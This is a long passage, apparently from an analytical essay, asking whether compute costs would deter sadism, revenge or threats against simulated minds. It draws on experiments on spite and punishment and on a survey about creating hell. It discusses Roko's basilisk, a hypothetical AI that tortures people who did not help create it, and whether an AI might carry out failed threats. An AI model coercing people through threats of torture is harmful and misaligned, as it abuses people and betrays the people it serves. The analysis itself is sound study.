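People can also be nastier in groups. Bauer et al., in *Nastiness in Groups*, studied destructive choices that cost the people making them money. Jeon and Mago report that the study included more than 10,000 people, and that the rate of destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group. The rate dropped again when others could see who was responsible or when the group had to discuss its reasons. Someone who torments a simulated mind on a home computer could hide what they did, like the students in the hidden version of Abbink and Sadrieh's game, and members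 of an online club for this would also share the blame.

### Working to hurt an innocent person

Money games don't measure whether people enjoyed what they did. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for enjoyment more directly. They gave 71 psychology students a questionnaire with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", then had each student choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. The bugs were named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

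Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs themselves. Those with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose this, and among high scorers, those who believed they had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had picked another job. But Buckels and colleagues offered only unpleasant jobs, because most students would have taken a pleasant one, so the experiment can't show how many people would choose killing over ordinary entertainment.

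In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, supposedly in another room. The winner of each trial could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent always set the blast to zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver a blast immediately. The other 39 had to count how often a given letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast.

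Students with higher sadism scores did this chore more often, but the link was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08) once Buckels and colleagues allowed for gender and other dark traits, such as psychopathy. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. The chore was also just a few minutes of tedious work.

A later study used similar tasks, in which participants could grind bugs or direct noise at an actor in a recorded video. Some participants again enjoyed the tasks, but psychopathy was the best predictor of that pleasure, according to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*. Buckels and colleagues had attributed the appetite for cruelty to sadism and described psychopaths' aggression as mostly a means to an end. So the behaviour seems easier to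 reproduce than the explanation of which trait drives it.

### What a demand curve for cruelty shows

A demand curve shows how much of something people buy at each price. The share of people who would buy cruelty at a given price is the share whose limit in the spending condition, v/λ, is above that price. Suppose 30 people in 100 would pay ten cents to hurt someone and five would pay $10. Raising the price from ten cents to $10 would deter the 25 whose limits are in between. With enough points on the curve, we could work out how many sadists a rise in the price of compute would stop.

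The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. *Fear the evil eye* puts the elasticity of demand for burning below one for prices up to about 22 pence in the pound. If demand for torment were similar, doubling the price of compute would reduce torment by less than half, and sadists would spend more on it overall.

The wider evidence also suggests that a small charge makes little difference. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with about 24,000 participants. People chose to destroy in 34% of cases when it was free and 28% when it cost them something. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, a charge made people destroy somewhat less often but didn't clearly reduce the amount destroyed. We would most like to know whether a large charge deters more people than a small one,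 but the designs varied too much for Karakostas and colleagues to test this.

These prices were all tiny, and someone who treats 2 pence and 25 pence as much the same may not see $2,000 and $25,000 that way. Zizzo and Oswald accepted that larger sums might make people more sensitive to price, although they noted that higher stakes had changed behaviour surprisingly little in bargaining experiments. Players' fear of having their own money burned may also explain some of the insensitivity. Jeon and Mago report that when Zizzo later removed that risk, players burned less and paid more attention to the cost. People who hurt others purely for amusement may therefore be easier to deter than the original experiment suggests.

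The harm was also tiny. Most people who would destroy a stranger's £5 would presumably be horrified at the idea of torturing that stranger for an hour. In the spending condition, their v would fall below zero as the harm grew, while a committed sadist's v would rise. We can learn little about sadists, who may be very rare, from a curve that averages both groups. If one person in a million would pay for simulated torment, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion, but a study of 116 people would almost certainly include none of them.

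### Scarcity and destructiveness

Poorer people should buy less cruelty if they want it as much as everyone else does, because each dollar matters more to them (λ is higher). Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, found something closer to the opposite among 120 people in livestock-farming communities in southern Namibia. Half lived on land that produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half on land that produced less than 100. They all shared an ethnic group and a language. The difference in grazing came from the soil, and hardly anyone had moved between the areas, so it is unlikely that spiteful people had gathered on the worse land.

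Each participant received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay one dollar to destroy five of an anonymous partner's dollars. In the area with poor grazing, 40% did so, compared with 23.3% in the better area. Many of them expected their partner to attack, but even among participants who didn't expect this, 22% in the poorer area and 7% in the better one destroyed their partner's money.

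The price was more serious here than in the student experiments. Almost a third of the participants gave up one Namibian dollar, about a fortieth of a day's wage, to inflict a small loss on a neighbour. For someone who earns $200 a day, the equivalent would be $5, more than the $3.50 it costs to rent a processor for an hour.

Prediger and colleagues think that living with scarcity and competition makes people more willing to be spiteful. If so, competition affects both sides of the spending condition. It gives people a stronger reason to avoid waste, as the economic argument says, but it may also make them more eager to see others lose. A participant who attacked ended up with nine dollars to the partner's five, unless the partner attacked too, so attackers may have wanted to get ahead of a rival without taking pleasure in anyone's suffering.

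The gap between the areas is only ten people, 24 against 14, and barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups also gave about the same amount to a common pot in another game, so the gap doesn't mean that scarcity made people worse in general. But two later studies in Jeon and Mago's review point the same way. In one, Syrian refugees were more destructive in the parts of a camp with fewer facilities. The other found more destruction in areas with better access to markets, especially where religious norms or community punishment were weak.

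### Actors in place of victims

A person who wants entertainment might be satisfied with a convincing imitation of suffering, as Shulman suggested in the comments under his 2012 post about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. A reader worried that wealthy people might pay for private digital paradises in which other minds suffered, as the victims of sadists or as background characters in violent games. Shulman, who assumed that minds descended from ours would be in charge, replied that he expected the trend against cruelty to continue and technology to help. His examples were meat grown without animals and "perfect actor" programs, which could put on a show of pain and might even enjoy the performance.

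He also thought people might pay to offset any suffering they caused, as some do for their carbon emissions. The victims would be designed to entertain, not to suffer as intensely as possible, so a small sum spent on minds designed purely for happiness might outweigh much of their suffering. This would not help the victims, and it assumes that one mind's happiness can make up for another's pain.

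If an actor and a real victim give the same show, a buyer will choose the victim only if having a real one is worth more to them than the difference in price. The table shows four invented buyers, each of whom will buy one or the other.

| What the buyer wants | Extra value of a real victim | Choice if the actor is $3 cheaper | Choice if the actor is $3 dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good show in which nobody gets hurt | −$10 | Actor | Actor |
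| A good show, whether or not anyone suffers | $0 | Actor | Victim |
| Preferably a real victim | $1 | Actor | Victim |
| A real victim above all | $20 | Victim | Victim |

The cost of compute could do more good here than elsewhere in the economic argument. A buyer who wouldn't give up cruel entertainment altogether might still switch to an actor to save $3. People respond more strongly to prices when they have a close substitute. The money-burning experiments didn't offer one, because participants couldn't enjoy destroying a rival's £5 while the rival kept the money.

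For this to work, actors have to use less compute than victims. They may well do so, since an actor only has to produce what the audience sees and hears, while a victim's whole mind has to run. Language models already write convincing cries for help without anyone simulating a brain. But an actor that could stay convincing through hours of close attention might need a mind nearly as complex as a victim's. And if someone had already copied a suitable mind, using it might take fewer resources than developing an actor. A legal penalty for using real victims would make actors the more attractive option again.

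Acted cruelty could also strengthen the taste for real cruelty. Andy Martens and colleagues reported in *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), an earlier experiment with a fake bug-killing machine, that people who began by killing bugs went on to kill more. If that applies here, using actors could reduce the number of victims at first but increase the demand for them later.

### Spectators, dupes and purists

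Many people just want a spectacle. Horror films have large audiences, and hardly any viewers mind that the actors are unhurt. People can react strongly even when they know that nothing is real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Mel Slater and colleagues asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a woman they knew existed only in virtual reality. Those who could see and hear her protest still showed signs of stress. Perfect actors should therefore satisfy these people completely, though, as Bostrom suggested, stimulating the brain directly may be a more efficient way to produce the thrill.

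Other customers want a real victim but can't tell whether they have one. Both experiments by Buckels and colleagues relied on such people. The bugs survived and the opponent was imaginary, yet students with high sadism scores enjoyed the killing they thought they had done. A seller could supply an actor, call it a victim and keep the difference in cost. Once buyers suspected this, they would have little reason to pay extra for a victim. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes the same problem with used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, they won't pay what the good ones are worth, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

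Someone who pays for a simulated character that only acts out suffering can't easily check that it feels nothing, and the seller may not know either. If characters that really suffer were cheaper, a dishonest or careless seller could supply them to customers who would be appalled to find out.

Actors won't satisfy a customer who insists on a real victim and checks. This customer might demand a copy of a particular person's brain, with records showing where the scan came from. The shipowner and the djinn in Aguirre's story are examples. Such people exist, and courts in the United States and Britain have convicted some who paid for videos of cruelty to real animals, even though fictional violence is legal, plentiful and often free. Because these buyers won't accept a substitute, the argument from cost has to rely on the price of the victim alone.

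### Cruelty to chatbots and game characters

Players of *The Sims*, a game about running a household, have been trapping and drowning their characters for more than twenty years. Some people now treat chatbots cruelly too. *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (2022), by Ashley Bardhan of the news site Futurism, described users of the companion app Replika who insulted and threatened their chatbots and then posted about it online. When one user threatened to delete the app, the chatbot generated replies begging him not to.

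Some people enjoy having power over something that pleads, but they may not want it to suffer. Most players of *The Sims* know that the characters feel nothing, and many would stop if they thought otherwise. *Robot Abuse* (Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, 2005) repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the strongest electric shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's version, where the victim seemed to be a person in the same room. The participants were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure pleasure, but it suggests that many people will do things to a machine that they would refuse to do to a person.

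Counting abused chatbots would therefore greatly overstate the demand for real victims. Some abusers may still want a real victim, but a sadist who believes the chatbot can feel, or who uses it because no real victim is available, would type much the same messages as someone who is only playing.

Researchers could separate them by offering users two characters that behave identically, saying that only one can feel pain, and varying the difference in price. People who avoid the one that supposedly feels pain want a harmless show. People who take whichever is cheaper don't care either way. People who pay extra for the pain pose a problem for the economic argument, and the largest premium they would pay is the extra value of a real victim in the table above. As with the bugs, nobody would have to suffer, because participants would only need to believe that one character feels pain.

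People who don't care whether simulated characters can suffer could do a great deal of harm, even if hardly anyone would pay extra for characters that can. Suppose 100 million people play a game in which they sometimes torment the characters, and an update gives those characters minds that can suffer. The players might not notice any difference or believe anyone who told them. They already think the game is worth its price, so most would keep playing unless the update made it much more expensive.

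## Revenge and deserved punishment

Retribution means making people suffer because they seem to deserve it, whatever effects this has. It therefore requires someone who is guilty and who really suffers, so an actor would be no use to someone who wants a murderer punished. A retributivist may feel obliged to spend resources on punishment even when it won't change anyone's behaviour.

### Paying to punish

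Economists use a game about a shared project to study the wish to punish. In a typical version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in. Each token put in pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If three players put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the three end up with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. The players then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily even though they gained no money by it. The further someone fell below what the rest of the group gave, the more the others punished them.

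In their best-known experiment, from 2002, Fehr and Gächter put 240 students into new groups after every round, so that nobody met the same player twice. Each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target. Over six rounds, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and about a third did so more than five times. The punishers couldn't profit if a free rider behaved better afterwards, though they may have hoped that later groups would benefit.

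Some people pay to punish others even when the punishment can't teach a lesson. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) cites research in which people punished players who would never find out about it. The paper's own study of 2,010 British and American adults suggests, though, that pure revenge is rare. Participants played six games in which another player might take 20 pence from someone, and they could pay 10 pence to destroy some of that player's money, usually 30 pence. The researchers worked out which choices each motive would produce across all six games. Only 11 people exactly matched the revenge pattern, while 265 matched one of two patterns aimed at reducing inequality, and 873 never punished anyone.

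The strict test for revenge required people to punish a player who had gained at their expense even when a computer had made the decision. Someone who took revenge only for deliberate theft would have matched the pattern for deterrence, but only 15 people matched that pattern. Another 41% of participants fitted none of the patterns, and revenge may have been one of several motives for them.

### How much less people buy when the price rises

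In *Do non-strategic sanctions obey the law of demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2006) randomly varied the price of punishment in a similar game, again with new partners every round. Players bought less punishment when it cost more. Some still bought it when removing a dollar from another player's earnings cost them more than a dollar. These players can't have been trying to catch up with the free rider, because each purchase left them further behind.

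The economist Jeffrey Carpenter published an estimate of the demand curve for punishment in 2007. He too found that people bought less punishment as the price rose, but the amount fell by a smaller percentage than the price increased. Demand for destroying other people's money was similarly insensitive to price.

In an early draft, Carpenter reported that players with more money bought more punishment. A later version reported that they bought less, and described the effect of income as weak. If people lose interest in punishing others as they get richer, the very rich will be less dangerous than the shipowner's example suggests, but how players respond to a few extra dollars in a laboratory is limited evidence of what a billionaire would do.

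Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl found that the amount of punishment also depends strongly on the ratio of its cost to its impact, according to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*. Fehr and Gächter's students gave up one token to take away three. If $3.50 rented enough computing to simulate an hour of agony, someone who thought the agony was deserved would consider that ratio very favourable.

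Outside the laboratory, people who punish someone risk retaliation. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes a field experiment in which people could confront a stranger who had broken a social norm, or refuse to help them. People punished serious violations no more than minor ones, and they worried more about retaliation when the violation was serious. A simulated victim can't retaliate, so simulation removes a deterrent that now protects the people others would most like to punish.

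### A survey about creating hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as agreement. The first statement began, "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", so that all evil people would be punished with extreme suffering forever. The second was that the participant would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the world should have such a system.

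The researchers used two further questions to test whether people meant it. The first was how long the most evil people should have to endure unbearable pain, with eleven possible answers from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to "Millions of years" and "Forever". The second was what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" and gave a proportion of at least 1%.

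| Statement | Consistent and concerning in the US, UK and Pakistan | In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Elsewhere, the researchers put the figure for China at roughly 16% to 19%, depending on the statement. Most people there are atheists or agnostics, so belief in hell can't be the whole explanation.

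These percentages cover only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, didn't report answering with complete honesty, or gave an age outside the range 18 to 110. They also asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and excluded anyone whose answers for this and for eternal pain added up to more than 110%. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed all the checks. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

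Critics still questioned the data. One thought something must have gone wrong because a table showed a quarter of the Chinese participants saying that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal torment. The researchers replied that the table included people who had failed the checks. After the exclusions, a quarter of the Chinese participants put the proportion at 10% or more, which is still startling. The critic answered that if so many people in one country had answered carelessly, those who passed the checks were probably less careful too, and suggested using response times to estimate how many. The researchers had not recorded the time spent on each question, and they were reluctant to model carelessness in other ways because that would require strong assumptions.

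Their main defence was that random clicking was unlikely to produce all three answers. If clicks were spread evenly, the chance would be about 4% (three in seven for agreeing, one in eleven for "Forever", and nearly certain for at least 1%). That is well below most figures in the table, but not negligible compared with the lowest. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would meet all three conditions, but would also say that everyone deserves an extremely happy life, and so would fail the 110% test. The researchers also report that including people who failed the checks made little difference to the main results.

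More fundamentally, it's unclear what participants meant by their answers. The researchers suggest that some, hurrying to earn more per hour, may have read the statement about hell as asking whether they disapproved of evil people. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. The participants came from online panels and don't represent their countries. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many people in the world want a hell, but its results make it hard to believe that very few do.

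Wanting hell was modestly correlated with sadism (ρ = 0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It was slightly more correlated with views such as the belief that some texts or traditions are always right and nobody should doubt them. Many people who would never hurt a bug for fun may still believe in eternal torment for the wicked.

### Approval and willingness to pay

Agreeing with a statement in a survey costs nothing and affects no one, so it is evidence at most that v is above zero, not that v exceeds λp. Most people who approve of something never spend money on it.

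Suppose 100 people say that a notorious killer should suffer forever (the numbers here are invented). Sixty are only expressing disgust and would refuse if someone offered to arrange it. Twenty-five would pay up to $1 for a year of his suffering, ten would pay up to $100, and five would pay up to $50,000. If a year costs $31,000, the middle estimate for rented processors, only five will buy it. At $50 there are 15 buyers, and at ten cents there are 40. Lowering the price brings the number of buyers closer to the number who say he should suffer, but the other 60 would refuse even if it were free.

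Claessens and colleagues found some evidence of people between these two positions. Of the participants who never punished anyone, 72% said that they hadn't wanted to pay but would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. Agreement was low in the sample as a whole, which they take as a sign that people were not very sensitive to cost. But participants who had already paid to punish had no reason to agree that they hadn't wanted to pay. Among those who abstained, the ten pence charge may have stopped many people who had nothing against the punishment itself.

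Lack of money is only part of what stops people from acting on what they approve of. Someone who wanted to torture an enemy today would have to find him, overpower him and listen to him scream. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that powerful AI could make acting on a preference as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because the person would only have to tell the AI once what they wanted. The crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably couldn't have brought themselves to kill the same people by hand. If answering the survey also ordered the punishment, the figures in the table would be a better guide to what people would do, although some would surely hesitate once they realised the punishment was real.

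Governments can also fund punishments that people approve of but no individual would pay much for. One killer's suffering can satisfy everyone who wants it, so they can share the cost. Split among 50 million taxpayers, $31,000 is about six hundredths of a cent each. A voter who would never rent a processor to make him suffer might happily vote for a party that promised to do it.

### Roache's thousand-year sentence

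In 2013 a British court sentenced Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather to at least 30 years in prison each for murdering the four-year-old, whom they had starved and beaten. The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, called these sentences "almost laughably inadequate" and discussed how future technology might make them more severe. Prisons might extend criminals' lives so that they could serve hundreds of years, or slow their perception of time. They might also upload a criminal's mind to a computer and run it a million times faster, so that the criminal served 1,000 years in eight and a half hours.

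Newspapers picked up the story, and Roache later added a note saying that she didn't advocate these methods. She also doubted that uploading would ever be a practical punishment, because we would need to know whether the program was the same person as the criminal. The scan might kill the criminal, or produce a copy who had never hurt anyone. A conscientious court would care more about these doubts than someone like the shipowner, who is content to torment a copy.

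Roache thought a 1,000-year sentence served by an uploaded mind would be much cheaper for the taxpayer than keeping a prisoner alive that long. The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* puts the cost of a British prisoner at more than £30,000 a year, or over £30 million for 1,000 years. But running the mind faster doesn't reduce the total computing the sentence needs. At the middle estimate, a million-fold speed-up would take a million processors, if the work could be divided among so many. Renting them for eight and a half hours would cost about $30 million, roughly the same as renting one processor for 1,000 years. The program would be much cheaper than a prison only if minds needed less computing than the middle estimate or the state had processors to spare.

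Speed would also make a sentence harder to reverse. A prisoner serving 1,000 years in a cell might benefit from an appeal, a pardon or a change of government. If a court ordered the accelerated sentence in the morning, the prisoner would have served it by the evening, before anyone could reconsider.

One of Roache's readers made a version of the economic argument, writing that society would be unlikely to use the means of extending life for retribution if they were scarce. Roache replied that we already use a limited resource, public money, to punish people. Prisons also protect the public from dangerous people, so not all of that money pays for retribution. Still, voters accept the expense when they could have had more hospitals or lower taxes.

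Another reader pointed out that anyone who wanted criminals to suffer more didn't need new technology, since whips and racks already work well. Britain doesn't use them because people think it would be wrong. Roache agreed that the state shouldn't torture, and said she was looking for punishments harsher than today's but short of torture. A whip costs far less than a year in prison, so price isn't what prevents flogging, just as it isn't what prevents cruelty to animals.

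### Few victims, but no fixed end

A sadist who wants more suffering always has a use for another victim, whereas a retributivist needs someone to blame. Once a killer is suffering, making a thousand more copies of him suffer wouldn't obviously make the world more just, and some retributivists would object to punishing copies at all. A few victims could therefore be enough for people who blame only a handful of criminals, however cheap computing became.

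Those few could still suffer for a very long time. Most retributivists believe punishment should be proportional to the crime, which limits it in ordinary cases. But on this view, if one murder deserves 30 years of punishment, a dictator responsible for a million murders deserves 30 million years. The eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards argued that any sin against an infinitely great God deserves infinite punishment. In the hell survey, 18% to 19% of British and American participants chose "Forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, as did 32% to 43% in the other countries.

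Until now, death has limited how long any punishment could last. In 1989 a Thai court sentenced Chamoy Thipyaso to 141,078 years in prison for fraud. Nobody expected her to serve the full sentence, and she was free within a decade. One of Roache's readers worried that life extension could turn such symbolic sentences into real ones. A simulated prisoner wouldn't age, and if the prisoner broke down, the operator could restore them from a saved copy.

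Cost wouldn't set much of a limit either. If money earns a return of r a year after inflation, a fund of p/r will pay an annual bill of p forever. At 5%, $620,000 would cover the $31,000 annual rent for one brain-sized mind. That is only 30% more than the roughly $477,000 needed to pay for 30 years. An owner who had a spare processor and paid only for electricity would need $9,800, plus the cost of replacing the hardware. A vengeful person could set up such a punishment and die believing that it would never end, although no investment is likely to pay 5% forever and someone might shut the machine down.

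The number of victims affects the cost much more. Punishing 1% of humanity, the smallest proportion that counted as concerning in the survey, would mean simulating about 80 million people. At the middle estimate, renting the processors would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, and the electricity alone would cost $39 billion. Hardly anyone could pay that today, but millions of people could afford to punish one enemy for as long as they lived.

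## Threats, payments to abstain and extortion

Unlike a vengeful person, who wants the suffering itself, someone who threatens to cause suffering may not want it at all, only what other people will give to prevent it. If those people refuse and the person causes the suffering anyway, the result is an executed threat. The argument from opportunity cost looks especially strong in this case, because causing the suffering can no longer make anyone give in.

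### Why nobody should carry out a failed threat

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two things that people call threats. A shopkeeper who threatens to match a rival's price cut is only announcing what he would want to do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way doesn't want to do it, even after the other driver refuses, and he gains only if the other driver believes him.

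The economist Reinhard Selten later formalised Schelling's ideas about credible threats, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on their work notes. In 1978 Selten imagined a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then decides how to respond. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives the payoffs for a single town:

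```
Competitor
├── stays out ....................... chain 5, competitor 1
└── enters → Chain
             ├── shares the market .. chain 2, competitor 2
             └── starts a price war . chain 0, competitor 0
```

The chain wants to keep its profit of 5, so it threatens a price war. But once the competitor has entered, the chain gets 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights, so a chain that cares only about profit will share. The competitor can work this out in advance, so it enters.

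Selten showed that if everyone reasons perfectly and knows all the payoffs, the chain can't frighten off later competitors by fighting in the first few towns. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened in the 19th town, which makes fighting there pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten called this a paradox because he found it more plausible that the chain would deter its competitors.

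Once the other side refuses, a person who has threatened to run a suffering simulation is in the same position as the chain, and can only choose between paying for the compute and saving the money.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known use of this reasoning was in reply to Roko, a Less Wrong user who suggested in 2010 that an AI might torture people who had failed to help create it. Roko argued that anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to help. Other users objected that by the time the AI could torture anyone, those people would already have made their choices, so the torture would only waste resources.

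Yudkowsky, who founded Less Wrong, deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years. In an August 2014 Reddit comment, he called the waste of resources the most blatant obstacle to Roko's idea. Under causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, and a punishment can't affect a choice somebody made years earlier.

But Yudkowsky added that causal decision theory has rivals. Suppose two identical programs must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, each should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other program does. Yet because the programs are identical, they will make the same choice and get $1 each when they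 could have had $10.

Yudkowsky and others have proposed theories under which such programs should cooperate. Under these theories, an agent considers what its choice implies about the choices of others who resemble it or can predict it. Such an agent might also carry out a threat that has failed, because the threat could only have worked if others predicted that the agent would carry it out. Yudkowsky accepted that most arguments for cooperating in this game also count against the objection about wasted resources.

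He still didn't think the basilisk would work. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't spend resources carrying it out, so nobody should believe the threat without very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons. He thought no human had that knowledge. Two AI systems might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence, but he saw no reason for anyone to work hard to understand a blackmailer when that would make its threat credible.

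### How people end up carrying out threats

Threats can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Schelling explained that people can commit themselves to a threat, for instance by staking their reputation on it or by handing it over to an agent who is paid for carrying it out. They hope this will make the threat look certain enough that the other side gives in and it never has to be carried out. If the other side refuses anyway, both would be better off cancelling the commitment, but they may fail to do so because each way of backing down suits one side better than the other.

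Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Advanced AI might provide one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help people who want to trade but don't trust each other. The same technology could presumably make threats iron-clad too.

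Reputation is another reason to carry out a threat. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, changed one assumption in Selten's game. In their versions, competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is an unusual kind that either profits from price wars or can only fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because every price war makes later competitors more afraid that it is the unusual kind. Nearly all of them stay out, and only those near the end enter.

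In Trockel's example, the chain fights the first seven competitors, which scares off the next nine. It earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those nine towns, more than the 40 it would have earned by sharing the market in all 20. So carrying out a failed threat can be profitable if there are more people to threaten and they find out about it.

The same models suggest that a few real sadists could make other people's threats more effective. Schelling noted that someone might pretend to want revenge so badly that they don't care what they lose by it, although this is easiest for people who really feel that way. The pretence would fool no one if nobody were cruel for the sake of cruelty, but if one person in a thousand were, someone who only wanted money might carry out a threat to be mistaken for a sadist.

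Some threats end in harm by mistake. One side may commit to carrying out a threat just as the other commits to never giving in. Either may misjudge how much the other cares, or miss a message. People may also deliberately leave the outcome to chance. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* about Schelling's award credits him with showing that uncertain retaliation is more credible and more efficient than certain retaliation. If every refusal carries a 10% risk of retaliation, about one in ten will end in harm even if nobody makes a mistake.

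### What a threat costs

The price of compute does little to discourage threats, because the person making one pays it only if the threat fails. Let s be the chance that the other side gives in, T the amount demanded and c the cost of carrying out the threat. Someone who can't back down gains on average if

sT > (1 − s)c

Suppose T is $1 million and c is $31,000, the annual rent for one brain-sized mind at the middle estimate. The threat is then worth making if its chance of success is above 3%. Doubling the price of compute raises this threshold only to about 6%. For an owner who pays $490 for electricity, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough.

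A legal penalty can matter far more. An expected penalty of $500,000 for making the threat, whether or not it succeeds, raises the required chance of success from 3% to just over 50%.

The cost of compute doesn't limit the size of threats very well either. Schelling observed that no threat is too large if people believe it, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. Expense restrains threats mainly when it makes them hard to believe.

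### Paying someone to abstain

Bargaining can also protect potential victims. If somebody will pay an actor not to run a suffering simulation, the actor who runs it loses that payment as well as the compute. Writing b for the payment, the spending condition for the first hour becomes

v/λ > p + b

The shipowner would pay up to $20 to make a copy of his former partner suffer for an hour, and renting the processor costs $3.50. With no other offer, he rents it and comes out $16.50 ahead. If the partner's daughter offers him $18 to leave the copy alone, the hour would cost him $21.50, including the payment he would give up, so he takes her money. Any offer above $16.50 would be enough, and the daughter gains as long as preventing the suffering is worth more to her than she pays.

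This still works when compute is almost free. If the shipowner had an idle processor and paid only six cents for an hour's electricity, the daughter would have to offer $19.94 instead of $16.50. However cheap the compute became, she would never have to offer much more than the $20 the hour is worth to him.

Buying off a richer man with an inexhaustible hatred would cost more. The shipowner in the earlier example had $4 million a year and spent $1.5 million of it on 30,000 hours of torment at $50 an hour. If he gave that up, he could spend the $1.5 million on other things he enjoys, so a payment would only have to make up the difference in his enjoyment. The same logarithmic formula puts this at about $555,000 a year, or $18.50 for each hour prevented. A hundred thousand people could cover it by giving $6 each.

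### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for any exchange made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to help the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal. Victoria could also pay someone directly to stop eating meat, much as the daughter pays the shipowner.

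MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral trade could greatly help digital minds. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, the minority who cared could pay the others to treat them better, provided this was cheap. Such payments seem best suited to instrumental suffering. The indifferent company that wouldn't spend an extra $15 on a painless process would switch if somebody paid it slightly more than that.

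Gratuitous suffering is harder to prevent through trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where the same resources can satisfy both sides, as when one person wants future beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise. But a mind cannot be blissful and tormented at once. A sadist might still trade if he wants other things more, as the shipowner does, but someone who always wants more suffering above all else has little reason to.

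Krauss (2019), in *Moral Market Design*, proposes an organised market in which people could pay others to give up legal behaviour that the buyers consider immoral. He would admit only sellers who see nothing morally at stake in what they give up. That would exclude a retributivist who considers punishment a duty, though such a person might refuse the money as a bribe anyway. Krauss also excludes illegal behaviour, because people have no right to engage in it and so have nothing to sell. The daughter has to pay the shipowner to abstain only where torment is legal, since a ban would require him to abstain unpaid or risk the penalty.

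Trust is another problem, which Ord divides into two parts. The first is whether the other person is keeping the bargain. The shipowner could take the daughter's $18 and then secretly torment the copy. Ord suggests that people hand over a deposit, which they lose if they are caught cheating. Cheating for an hour would gain the shipowner $16.50, so if the chance of discovery were one in a thousand, the deposit would have to exceed $16,500.

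The second part is whether the person would have behaved differently without the deal, which even they may not know. Suppose a charity pays $20 to anyone who promises to give up an hour of torment they had planned. If one sadist applies along with 99 people who would never have hurt anyone, the charity spends $2,000 to prevent one hour of torment.

### How concern invites extortion

Those 99 people are only pretending, but others might create a real danger to get paid for removing it. In 2005 somebody set up a website with photographs of a rabbit called Toby and threatened to kill and eat him unless people sent $50,000. Plenty of people eat rabbits, and this threat had force only because strangers cared what happened to Toby.

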